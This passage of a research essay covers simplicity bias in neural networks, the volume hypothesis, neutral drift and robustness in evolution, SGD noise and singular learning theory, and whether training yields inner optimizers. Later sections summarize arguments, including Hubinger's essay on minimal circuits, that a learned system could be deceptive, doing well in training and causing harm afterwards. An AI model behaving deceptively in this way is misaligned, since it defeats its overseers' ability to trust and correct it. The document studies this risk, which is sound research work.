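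The researchers estimate that even in networks with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If the probability of each function falls as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is roughly what they found with small weights. If the probability falls only as 2<sup>−0.8*K*</sup>, adding 50 bits of complexity makes each function about a trillion times less likely, but there are so many more functions at the higher level that their combined probability is about a thousand times greater.

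Changing the size of the weights also changes where SGD starts, so the experiment alone cannot show that *P*(*f*) is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be without modelling SGD. They multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of a given complexity by the chance that the best functions of that complexity would fit the training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or 1 in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the main patterns for both sizes of weights. Larger tanh networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects also generalized worse when their starting weights were larger.

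The researchers were trying to explain why networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think SGD adds useful biases of its own, especially by helping networks learn which features of the data matter. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from such additional biases.

### The dispute over volume

Researchers still dispute how much SGD itself contributes to generalization. According to the volume hypothesis, SGD finds solutions that generalize well mainly because they take up much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalize badly. The alternative is that SGD favours solutions that generalize well even when they are rare.

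In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examined why two earlier tests disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and found that these networks generalized worse than ones trained with SGD. Yang and co-workers estimated how many weight settings lead to each level of performance, and found that in many cases the typical setting that fitted the data did as well as SGD or better. But the first test used at most 32 training examples, and the second used many more.

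Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, using networks whose 76,000 to 152,000 weights could each only be 1 or −1. Their program wandered through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. From the amount of steering this took, they could estimate how many settings have each combination, including very rare ones. They then compared the typical setting that fits all the training data with the result of SGD. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network:

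| Images | Number of training images | Typical random solution | SGD | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 24.6 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 8.4 |

With 30 images, SGD clearly found unusually good solutions. With 300, the gap was smaller in all 12 of their comparisons, which covered three networks, two sets of images, and gradient descent with and without random batches. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap grew again in four of the 12, and at 600 it was still between 5 and 14 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data increase. That fits their results, but they did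 not show that the gap ever closes, and ordinary networks have continuous weights.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how far a trained network's weights could move in different directions before its behaviour changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves in nearly the same way. Networks that fitted their training data but generalized badly had smaller regions, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

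For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random starting weights would land in the trained model's region is about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. Random draws would never find that region, but gradient descent did, so training can reach a solution that occupies a tiny volume. The hypothesis is only that, of two regions with equally low loss, training is more likely to end in the larger one.

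Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training amounts to drawing at random from all good solutions, is probably false. SGD would need an unrealistically long time to explore all the solutions, and within a single region it doesn't visit parts in proportion to their volume. They favour a weaker version, in which volume determines only which region training ends up in. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) develops an explanation of why random networks that fit their data can generalize, without assuming that SGD helps.

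On this evidence, the parameter–function map has a large effect on which functions training finds, and SGD has a separate effect that depends on the amount of data. The experiments that could measure both effects used small networks and image or yes-or-no tasks, so they don't show how the two compare in a large language model.

### The bias depends on the activation function

Not all networks share the bias. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) repeated the experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues and confirmed the bias for ReLU, but found that it could weaken or disappear with other choices of activation function, weight size and number of layers. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that ReLU networks keep their bias toward simple functions regardless of weight size or number of layers. A ReLU network needs precisely adjusted weights to compute a complex function, and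 random draws are unlikely to produce them. Networks with similar activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, also favour simple functions, but with tanh the result depends on the size of the weights.

The bias is not always useful. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used a learning procedure to design an activation function for each task. For image classification, the procedure produced a function almost identical to ReLU or GELU. For tabular data, predicting numerical values and some arithmetic tasks, it found functions that made complex solutions more likely, and the networks performed better. The same happened on tasks where networks tend to rely on shortcuts, which are easy cues that happen to match the right answers in the training data.

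Simplicity bias in neural networks therefore results from design choices that engineers can change. It resembles the bias in RNA or biomorphs because the same reasoning applies to many maps with short rules, not because networks and organisms work alike.

### A simple function can hide any algorithm

All of these measurements describe the complexity of outputs. For RNA, the researchers compressed a description of the folded structure, and for the small networks they compressed the list of 128 answers. Even for the tiles, where complexity was the number of edge types in a genome, they counted those in the smallest genome they could find for each shape rather than in the one that had evolved.

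*P*(*f*) counts every setting of the weights that computes *f*, whatever algorithm the network runs, so it doesn't show whether a network contains an inner optimizer. For example, the lookup table and the path-finder for the 34 million small mazes have the same *P*(*f*) and the same *K*(*f*). Some of the weight settings counted in *P*(*f*) might store routes and others might search for them, but none of these experiments measured how many do each.

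A low *K*(*f*) means that some short program computes the function, and for the mazes a short path-finding program does. But the network need not run that program, just as a monkey could produce the string 010101… by typing a much longer program than the shortest one. Simple outputs therefore do not show that a search is simple for a network to implement.

Even if gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling, and about as often, it may implement them with different algorithms. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with networks sampled according to the volume of weight space they occupy. Both kinds learned to do arithmetic on numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and both generalized well. When they were then made to memorize new examples with wrong answers, the sampled networks still got about 95%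 of the original test right, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks also used more independent directions in their weights, both before and after memorizing the wrong answers.

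## What changes under neutral drift while the output stays the same?

After an outer search finds a good solution, it can keep changing how the solution works as long as the outputs stay the same. In evolution, drift does this by spreading variants that are no fitter than the ones they replace. If two algorithms give the same outputs, but these changes lead to one more easily or away from it less often, that algorithm could become the more common one without ever scoring higher.

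The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most changes in genes spread by neutral drift. Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, compared proteins such as haemoglobin in different mammals. A chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, had changed at one position about every 28 million years. A mammal's genome is about 13 million times as long as the gene for such a chain, so at the same rate the genome would change by one letter roughly every two years. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could replace one gene variant only about every 300 generations, because the carriers of the old variant have to die or leave fewer offspring. No mammal could reproduce fast enough for selection to make a replacement every two years, so Kimura concluded that most of the changes had almost no effect on fitness. This became known as the neutral theory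 of molecular evolution, and it still allows selection to explain traits such as eyes and brains.

### The smallest difference that selection can act on

A variant does not need to be exactly neutral to spread by drift. Suppose that a population has *N* animals, each with two copies of every gene. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, gives the chance that a single new mutation eventually takes over:

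$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

Here *s* is the advantage from each copy of the mutation, and is negative if the mutation is harmful. When 4*Ns* is close to zero, *u* is close to 1/(2*N*), which is the chance for a mutation with no effect. When *Ns* is 2 or more, *u* is close to 2*s*, and selection dominates.

Suppose two brain circuits produce the same behaviour, but one uses slightly more energy, so each copy of the mutation that produces it lowers fitness by 0.001%. In a population of 1,000, this mutation has a 0.049% chance of taking over, compared with 0.050% for a neutral one. In a population of a million, a neutral mutation has a 1 in 2 million chance, and the harmful one has a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. Drift could therefore make the less efficient circuit standard in the small population, but almost certainly not in the large one.

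Real populations usually drift more than their headcount suggests, partly because some animals never breed. Biologists therefore replace *N* with the effective population size, *N*<sub>e</sub>, the size of an idealized population that would drift by the same amount. A common rule, which *GTDrift* calls the drift barrier, is that a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when *N*<sub>e</sub>*s* is between −1 and 1. In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) thinks neuroscientists should take this rule more seriously. They tend to assume that selection made how the brain encodes information efficient, even when it looks wasteful. Kim argues that some of the waste may result from drift, especially in species with a small *N*<sub>e</sub>.

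Biologists still disagree about how much of molecular evolution is neutral. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1% of mutations that change an amino acid are beneficial, far more than biologists had thought. On this account, evolution looks neutral because the environment often changes before a beneficial mutation can spread through the population, and the mutation may then be harmful. SciTechDaily notes that the data come from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, so the figure may not apply to animals. The dispute matters less for two algorithms that always give the same outputs, because they are equally fit in every environment, apart from any difference in the resources needed to run them.

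### Large populations become robust

Equally fit variants can still differ in how well they survive further mutation. Imagine three equally fit genotypes in a line, where a single mutation can turn each one into an adjacent one. Each genotype can also mutate in many other ways, all of them lethal. The middle genotype has two neutral neighbours and each end has one, so the average number of neutral neighbours is 4/3.

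A large population does not spread evenly over the three. Let *x* be the share of the population on the middle genotype, so that the two ends together hold 1 − *x*. The middle gains mutants from both ends, in proportion to 1 − *x*. The ends gain mutants from the middle, which can mutate in two directions, in proportion to 2*x*. The shares stop changing when the surviving mutants are split between the middle and the ends in the same way as the population itself:

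$$\frac{1-x}{(1-x)+2x} = x$$

The solution is *x* = √2 − 1, so about 41% of the population ends up with the middle genotype. The average individual then has 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = √2, or about 1.41, neutral neighbours. All three genotypes are equally fit, but individuals with the middle one have more offspring that survive mutation.

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved the general result. Let *G* be a table with a 1 for every pair of neutral genotypes that are one mutation apart and a 0 for every other pair, and let *P* be the list of their shares of the population. A large population settles where

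$$G P = \langle d \rangle P$$

Each genotype's share is proportional to the combined share of its neighbours. The average number of neutral neighbours, ⟨*d*⟩, is the largest eigenvalue of *G*. It depends only on the shape of the neutral network, not on the mutation rate or how harmful the other mutations are.

They checked this with simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, using a neutral network of 51,028 sequences. Its sequences have an average of 12.0 neutral neighbours out of 54 possible mutations. The theory predicts that a large population will settle at an average of 15.7, and simulated populations of 10,000 reached that average whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24.

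This requires a population that produces many mutations in each generation. A population that produces far fewer than one per generation is nearly uniform. In the three-genotype example, it is as likely to move from an end to the middle as to move back, so it spends a third of its time on each genotype and the average stays at 1.33. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare it to a blind ant that picks a direction at random and stays put if it can't step that way. In the RNA simulations, the average stayed near 12.0 when the population produced less than one mutation per generation, and reached 15.7 only when it produced more than about 500.

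Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested the idea on a real enzyme. In each generation they added random mutations, 1.4 per gene on average, and kept any variant with at least 75% of the original enzyme's activity, giving no advantage to higher activity. One population had 435 variants per generation, and 22 others had one each. At the end, 50% of random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the small ones. The enzymes from the large population were also more stable, which helps a protein keep its shape when it mutates. The researchers ran only one large population because the theory predicts that large populations all evolve in nearly the same way.

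Bloom and colleagues estimate that bacterial populations typically produce 10 to 100 mutations per protein in each generation, and that many viruses probably produce far more. They think populations of humans and other multicellular organisms are probably too small for their proteins to become robust in this way. A behaviour that depends on thousands of genes is a bigger target for mutation, so even an animal population might produce enough mutations for the behaviour to become robust. However, the theory assumes asexual reproduction, and mixing genes from two parents could change the result.

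### Complexity that selection did not favour

Drift can also make a system more complicated without making it work better. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named this process constructive neutral evolution in 1999. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a clock in which one powered gear drives all three hands. Adding another gear with its own power source changes nothing at first. If the original gear then loses power, the new one keeps the clock running. The clock now needs both gears, although it keeps time no better than before.

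Protein B might happen to stick to protein A without any benefit. A mutation that would normally ruin A's shape may then do no harm, because B holds A in shape. If that mutation spreads by drift, the cell comes to need this binding, and selection removes any mutation that weakens it. Only reversing the original mutation would make A independent again, but many other mutations could create further dependencies, so complexity tends to build up.

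A likely example is a molecular machine in fungi that contains a ring of proteins. According to *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*, the gene for one of these proteins was duplicated, and the original protein could have filled the positions that its two descendants now fill. Each descendant then lost a surface it needed for some of these positions, so fungi now need both. Researchers reproduced the two losses with one mutation in each protein.

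Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, argue that the same could happen to behaviour. In some stingless bees, workers bow, tremble and dart in and out of the cell before the queen lays an egg. The steps of this ritual vary between species, and queens often still lay when researchers place them with workers of another species, so many of the steps may be unnecessary. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for behaviour is much weaker than for molecules, and some of the steps may have benefits that biologists have missed. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also point out that drift alone has no tendency to increase complexity. Complexity increases when mutations add dependencies more often than they remove them, and decreases when the bias is reversed.

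An animal's brain could therefore be complicated even if the complexity never helped the animal. But constructive neutral evolution preserves a function while adding to the parts that the function needs, so it does not explain how an animal gains a new ability such as planning. Yet it could supply parts that selection later puts to use. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that this happened in ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, which may have begun as RNA alone and gained their own proteins through drift.

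### Valleys of equally good weights

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* why the weight settings that fit a network's training data tend to form continuous surfaces. If a network outputs one number per example, fitting *n* examples exactly puts *n* conditions on its *D* weights. This typically leaves *D* − *n* directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples would have 990,000 such directions.

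Several research groups have also found mode connectivity, meaning that simple paths of low loss connect the solutions from separate training runs. These connected solutions resemble a neutral network in RNA. However, the neural networks along a low-loss path could use different algorithms or give different outputs on new inputs.

A network with two weights shows how training can move along such a set. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the right answer for an input of 1 is 1, every setting with *ab* = 1 is perfect, including *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25. Now suppose that the labels are noisy, so that training gives the answer as 0 half the time and as 2 the other half. Let *e* be the network's output minus the label. With a loss of *e*<sup>2</sup>/2 and a learning rate of η, SGD subtracts η*eb* from *a* and η*ea* from *b*. After one step, the difference between the squares of the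 weights is

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2 e^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

The noise pushes the output up as often as down, but the formula contains *e*<sup>2</sup>, so an error in either direction shrinks the difference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and errors of about 1, the difference halves roughly every 7,000 steps. The weights drift toward *a* = *b* = 1, while the output stays close to 1.

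The sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a solution, falls from about 16 to 2. Li and colleagues measure it by adding up the curvature of the loss in all directions, which in this example gives *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>. Random changes of about 0.1 to each weight would raise the loss by an average of 0.08 at the start, but only 0.01 at the end.

Li and colleagues, building on work by Blanc and co-workers, describe a similar effect in larger networks. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the set of minimizers (the settings with the lowest loss), and the gradient pulls them back. Because the curvature varies along the set, the gradient also moves them sideways. This sideways movement depends on the square of the displacement, so displacements in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. With noisy labels, the weights drift steadily toward lower sharpness,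 at a speed proportional to the square of the learning rate.

SGD follows a single network, so the closest biological comparison is a small population with one genotype at a time. Such a population drifts without a preferred direction, like the blind ant, whereas SGD moves in a particular direction because its noise acts together with the curvature of the loss. SGD is more like a large population in that both move toward solutions that tolerate small changes. But the population does so because robust variants leave more surviving descendants, a mechanism SGD lacks because it has no competing variants.

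### How strong is the effect in practice?

The theory of Li and colleagues applies in the limit of very small learning rates. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, studied larger ones. They found that the noise is strongest in the directions in which the loss rises most steeply, and derived a limit on how sharp a solution can be if SGD is to stay there:

$$\lVert H \rVert_F \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}$$

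The left side is another measure of sharpness, based on the matrix *H* of the loss's curvatures. *B* is the batch size, and μ<sub>0</sub> measures how closely the noise lines up with the steep directions. Doubling the learning rate halves the limit, and quadrupling the batch size doubles it. SGD moves away exponentially fast from solutions whose sharpness exceeds the limit. So SGD avoids some solutions that fit the training data perfectly, even without a slow drift along the minimizers.

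Wu and colleagues also found that the noise shrinks in proportion to the loss. If a network fits every example exactly and the labels are not noisy, the noise disappears and the drift stops.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that noise had a limited role in networks that only multiply their inputs by a series of matrices. SGD learned the task's features in the same order as gradient descent without noise, but more slowly. They describe an ongoing dispute about whether noise matters in other networks. In some simple models, noise leads to solutions that use fewer weights. But in experiments with image networks and transformers (the type of network behind most language models), training that switched from high noise to low noise reached the same solution as training with low noise throughout.

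Lower sharpness also does not always mean a better solution. The two-weight network computes the same function at *a* = 4 and at *a* = 1, so it handles new inputs equally well at both points, even though one is eight times sharper.

### Counting the flat directions

Sharpness measures how steep the walls of a valley are, but valleys also differ in how many directions are flat. A solution with many flat or nearly flat directions is called degenerate. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this affects an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner does not train one network. It considers every setting of the weights and gives each a probability according to how well it explains the data. The probability of a whole region of settings is roughly e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is its free energy:

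$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

*L* is the lowest average loss per example in the region, *n* is the number of examples, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient, λ, is lower when the solution is more degenerate. In the simplest case, it is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The second term reflects volume because, as *n* grows, only settings within about 1/*n* of the lowest loss remain plausible, and these take up a share of the weight space roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−λ</sup>.

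Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, while solution B is more accurate but less degenerate, with a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 50:

| Number of examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 69 = 89 | 10 + 345 = 355 | A |
| 100,000 | 2,000 + 115 = 2,115 | 1,000 + 576 = 1,576 | B |

The learner switches from A to B at about 43,000 examples. But if two solutions have the same loss, more data only strengthens the preference for the more degenerate one, which has the lower λ. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ makes that solution about a million (1,000<sup>2</sup>) times as probable as the other. This could apply to two algorithms that give the same outputs, because λ depends on the weights around each solution and not only on the function. Degeneracy is also separate from sharpness. In the two-weight example, sharpness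 varies along the valley, but λ is ½ everywhere.

It is less clear how well this describes SGD. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018) conjectured in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* that SGD also concentrates on degenerate solutions with large volumes. They simulated gradient descent with added random noise on a surface with two equally deep valleys, one twice as wide as the other in every direction. The wider valley attracted a larger share of the runs as they increased the number of dimensions from one to five. In five dimensions, it has 32 times the volume of the narrower valley.

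They also measured how far they could move a trained network's weights in a random direction before the loss rose by 0.05. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the average distance was 45.4 with correct labels and 6.9 with random ones. This fits the conjecture, but the networks had learned different functions rather than different ways of computing the same one.

In the linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied, SGD did not always behave like a Bayesian learner. Without label noise, it ended at the same solution as noiseless gradient descent instead of spreading over the good solutions. With label noise, its final distribution was closer to a Bayesian learner's. They also note that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck partway along a flat direction. The free energy therefore indicates which solutions have an advantage, but not whether training will reach them.

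### Would drift favour a search?

Drift can leave old machinery in place after it stops being useful. *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch* describes a hormone receptor in molluscs that became stuck in its active form, so the hormone no longer controlled it. The parts that had responded to the hormone then decayed with no apparent effect on the receptor's activity. Traces of them have lasted more than 500 million years, and reversing a few mutations restores the response.

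Unused parts of a neural network might last longer than unused genes. Mutations continue to alter a gene that has lost its function, but a weight that does not affect any training output has a gradient of zero, so SGD does not change it. Many training methods include a penalty that gradually shrinks such weights, but without one, a network that once searched for its answers and later relied on stored ones could keep parts of the search mechanism. These parts might still affect its outputs on inputs outside the training data, much like the hidden genetic differences that biologists call cryptic variation.

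Drift could also favour searching over not searching, or the reverse, if one tolerates small changes better. Suppose the lookup table and the path-finder that solve the same mazes are each part of a network with 10,000 weights, of which the table depends on 1,000 and the path-finder on 100. A random change to one weight then damages the table 10% of the time and the path-finder 1% of the time. If only a perfect score is good enough, as in the model of van Nimwegen and colleagues, the path-finder is more robust.

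But damage to the table might spoil only one maze in a thousand, while damage to the path-finder might spoil all of them. The average change would then lower the table's score by 0.01% and the path-finder's by 1%. If the score falls gradually with each mistake, as a network's loss usually does, the table is more robust. These numbers are invented, and a real network might store its routes in overlapping weights or have spare copies of its search machinery. To find out which is more robust, researchers would have to make small random changes to both kinds of network and measure how much their outputs change.

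## Is an inner optimizer a simple solution?

A method for finding answers can be much shorter than a list of the answers. Hubinger and colleagues use this fact to argue that training could produce inner optimizers. Some tasks need a complicated policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. If the outer search favours simple systems, it should favour those that compress the policy. A search is one way to compress it, because the system stores a way of finding responses and a criterion for choosing among them instead of every response.

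Chess has an enormous number of possible positions, but a system can handle all of them with one strategy, looking ahead through the possible moves and using rules of thumb to decide which to examine. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules, so a search would simplify little. A system that has to learn random answers gains nothing from a search, because random answers can't be described more briefly than by listing them.

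Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single long maze. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, a list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might take 500 characters, or about 4,000 bits, and its length doesn't grow with the maze because it reads the layout from its input. An outer search with a strong enough bias toward short programs would therefore produce the general program, which could also solve other mazes even though it was trained on only one. With only 100 junctions, the list would be shorter than the general program.

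### How much searching is worth paying for?

The same paper contains a toy model of how the variety of a task affects the value of an inner search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one route out of eight takes three bits. The best amount of inner search is

$$x^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose there are *N* environments, each of which needs a completely different policy. The outer search performs *P* bits of optimization in total, and *P* is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It must use *f*(*x*) of these bits, where *f*(*x*) ≤ *P*, to build a system that itself performs *x* bits of optimization in each environment. The outer search uses the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits to tune the system's responses directly, and has to divide them among all *N* environments. The inner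 search runs afresh in each environment, so it contributes all *x* bits every time.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* is 1,000 bits. The expression is then highest at *x* = *N*/2, unless the budget runs out first:

| Number of environments | Best inner search | Direct tuning per environment | Total | Total without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 bits | 97.5 bits | 102.5 bits | 100 bits |
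| 100 | 31.6 bits | 0 bits | 31.6 bits | 10 bits |

With 10 environments, the inner search barely helps. With 100, the best inner search would be 50 bits, but that would take 2,500, and the outer search's budget is 1,000. The outer search therefore uses its whole budget on the largest inner search that fits, √1,000 or about 31.6 bits, which triples the total.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the environments have nothing in common. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, one reader points out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many different tasks with a single policy for predicting text. The model also assumes that a search takes the same effort to build however varied the environments are. Hubinger and colleagues argue that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere, though they accept that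 the effort will vary somewhat. Another reader objects that an efficient search needs knowledge of its environment. For example, finding the longest route through a network of roads is very hard in general but easy if no road ever leads back to an earlier point. The inner search can use this fact only if the outer search has built it in.

Changing either assumption shrinks the advantage at *N* = 100:

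| Version of the model | Best inner search | Total | Total without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 bits | 31.6 bits | 10 bits |
| A search costs ten times as much to build | 5 bits | 12.5 bits | 10 bits |
| A tenth of the tuning helps in every environment | 4.6 bits | 111.3 bits | 109 bits |

A search may also need several parts before it works at all. If these parts take 200 bits on top of *x*², a search is no longer worth building for 10 environments, because the best one brings the total down to 82.5 bits. It is still worth building for 100 environments.

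The formula also treats one bit of inner search as equal to one bit of direct tuning. This is reasonable only if the system has an accurate model of its options and their consequences, and if its criterion agrees with the outer search's score. A chess program has the exact rules of chess built in, but a system that has to learn how its environment works may search carefully and still choose badly.

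### A short program is not always a cheap one

The toy model is about performance, while the maze example depends on a bias toward short programs. Neural networks do tend to compute simple functions, but the probability of a function *f* is a sum over all the algorithms that could compute it:

$$P(f) = P(f, \text{search}) + P(f, \text{stored answers}) + P(f, \text{other})$$

Simplicity bias concerns only how likely a network is to have a given input–output behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. If 99.9% of the weight settings that give correct routes through the 34 million small mazes do so by storing the routes, a random sample from these settings would almost always be a lookup table, even though a short path-finding program exists.

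*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, objects to the compression argument because a program's length doesn't indicate how long it takes to run. Perhaps the shortest program for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. For ten items, this takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they write many searches. Training, by contrast, adjusts a calculation of fixed size. In the essay's example, this calculation has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of memory. If the network uses some of these resources to compare options, it has less left for working out a good response directly.

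The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might have no better method than searching. Its conclusion also depends on its definition of search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that search is any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan for it. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and may consider only a few complete solutions. A search like that could fit into a small budget. Another reader expects networks to learn many rules of thumb together with an efficient search that uses them, which would make the choice between the two a matter of degree.

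### The cost of a loop

A search usually repeats the same operation many times. The path-finder, for example, repeatedly marks every open square next to one it has already marked. In source code, this instruction takes up the same space whether the computer runs it ten times or ten thousand.

A feedforward network applies each layer's weights only once to a given input, so a network that marks squares in this way needs a separate copy of the marking step for every repetition. The shortest route through a five-by-five maze can take 16 moves, which requires 16 copies. In a maze of 101 by 101 squares, it can take 5,200. A network could replace those 5,200 copies with 13 rounds by working out which squares are within two moves of each other, then four, then eight, and so on, but it would have to keep track of about 100 million pairs of squares.

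Each copy also needs its own weights. Suppose that random weights implement one marking step with a probability of one in a million. The probability that they implement 16 independent copies is then 1 in 10<sup>96</sup>, while the probability for a network that uses the same weights 16 times is still one in a million. Training faces a similar problem, because gradient descent adjusts each copy separately and an improvement in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

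A recurrent network avoids this limitation by applying the same weights repeatedly, each time to its own previous result. A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word) in its input, but in parallel, so this does not create a loop within a single pass. When it writes text, however, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A search that would take many weights to carry out in a single pass could therefore take few in a language model that writes out its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that inner optimizers would be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them.

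Current networks favour calculations with relatively few sequential steps. Biological evolution has less reason to avoid long sequences. A comment in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* notes that a mutation which causes ten million sequential operations can still spread if it uses little energy. A search that is simple for a brain may therefore not be simple for a current network.

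### Would the smallest circuit search?

An outer search that penalized running time might avoid inner optimizers altogether. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to make the outer search do more of the computation in advance and store the results, whereas a penalty on description length would favour searching. Their speculative version of this idea concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. They conjecture that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem, measured by its number of gates, nor the shallowest, measured by its longest chain of gates from input to output, can be an inner optimizer.

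Intuitively, a minimal circuit does no unnecessary computation. If it compared several plans and always chose the same one, a circuit that just carried out that plan would be smaller.

Hubinger's essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that this may fail when the task itself involves learning. The essay is about deception, meaning that a system does well in training but causes harm in some later situation. Its argument starts with a case where the smallest circuit searches. Suppose each task provides some labelled images and requires labelling a new one. Storing a solution for every task takes more space as tasks are added, while a single learning algorithm can handle them all. Beyond some number of tasks, the smallest circuit should therefore contain a learning algorithm, which searches possible models for one that fits the labelled images. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one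 large task, whose smallest circuit also has to learn. That circuit is minimal, but the models it finds need not be, and one of them could be deceptive.

One commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The same proof would work for almost any property in place of deception. So it doesn't support the claim that a minimal circuit would search, which depends instead on examples like the one with images.

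Another commenter doubted these examples. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they cannot write the program directly, but the smallest circuit counts however hard it would be to find. It could therefore contain finished solutions and a rule for choosing the right one. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He argued that if there are enough such functions, it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent, which is itself a search. The commenter agreed that a table of solutions would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good rules of thumb to be faster than learning.

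Rules of thumb can't always replace a search. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* proposed a game in which the player starts with a random string and adds either A or B to it on each of ten turns. After each turn, the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one. The player wins if the final string, in binary, starts with a 1. No shortcut is known for predicting the function's output, so the player has to try sequences of letters. About half of the 1,024 sequences should win, so a few tries are usually enough. A table of winning sequences would need an entry for every starting string, or about 10<sup>77</sup> entries if the starting strings are as long as the function's outputs. The commenter who had defended rules of thumb accepted this example, but said that the claim was about realistic tasks.

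In gradient descent, the relevant measure of an algorithm's simplicity is how precisely the weights must be set for it to work, not how small a circuit it needs. The network has a fixed number of layers and weights, and leaving some of them unused does not reduce the computation needed to run it.

### Programs with flat directions

Singular learning theory measures this precision with the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when a solution tolerates more kinds of small change. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) relates λ to the internal structure of a program. Its programs are Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Ordinary rules cannot change by a small amount, so the paper allows a small probability that the computer running the program misreads an entry in the table. This places the separate programs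 in a continuous space, like the space of a network's weights.

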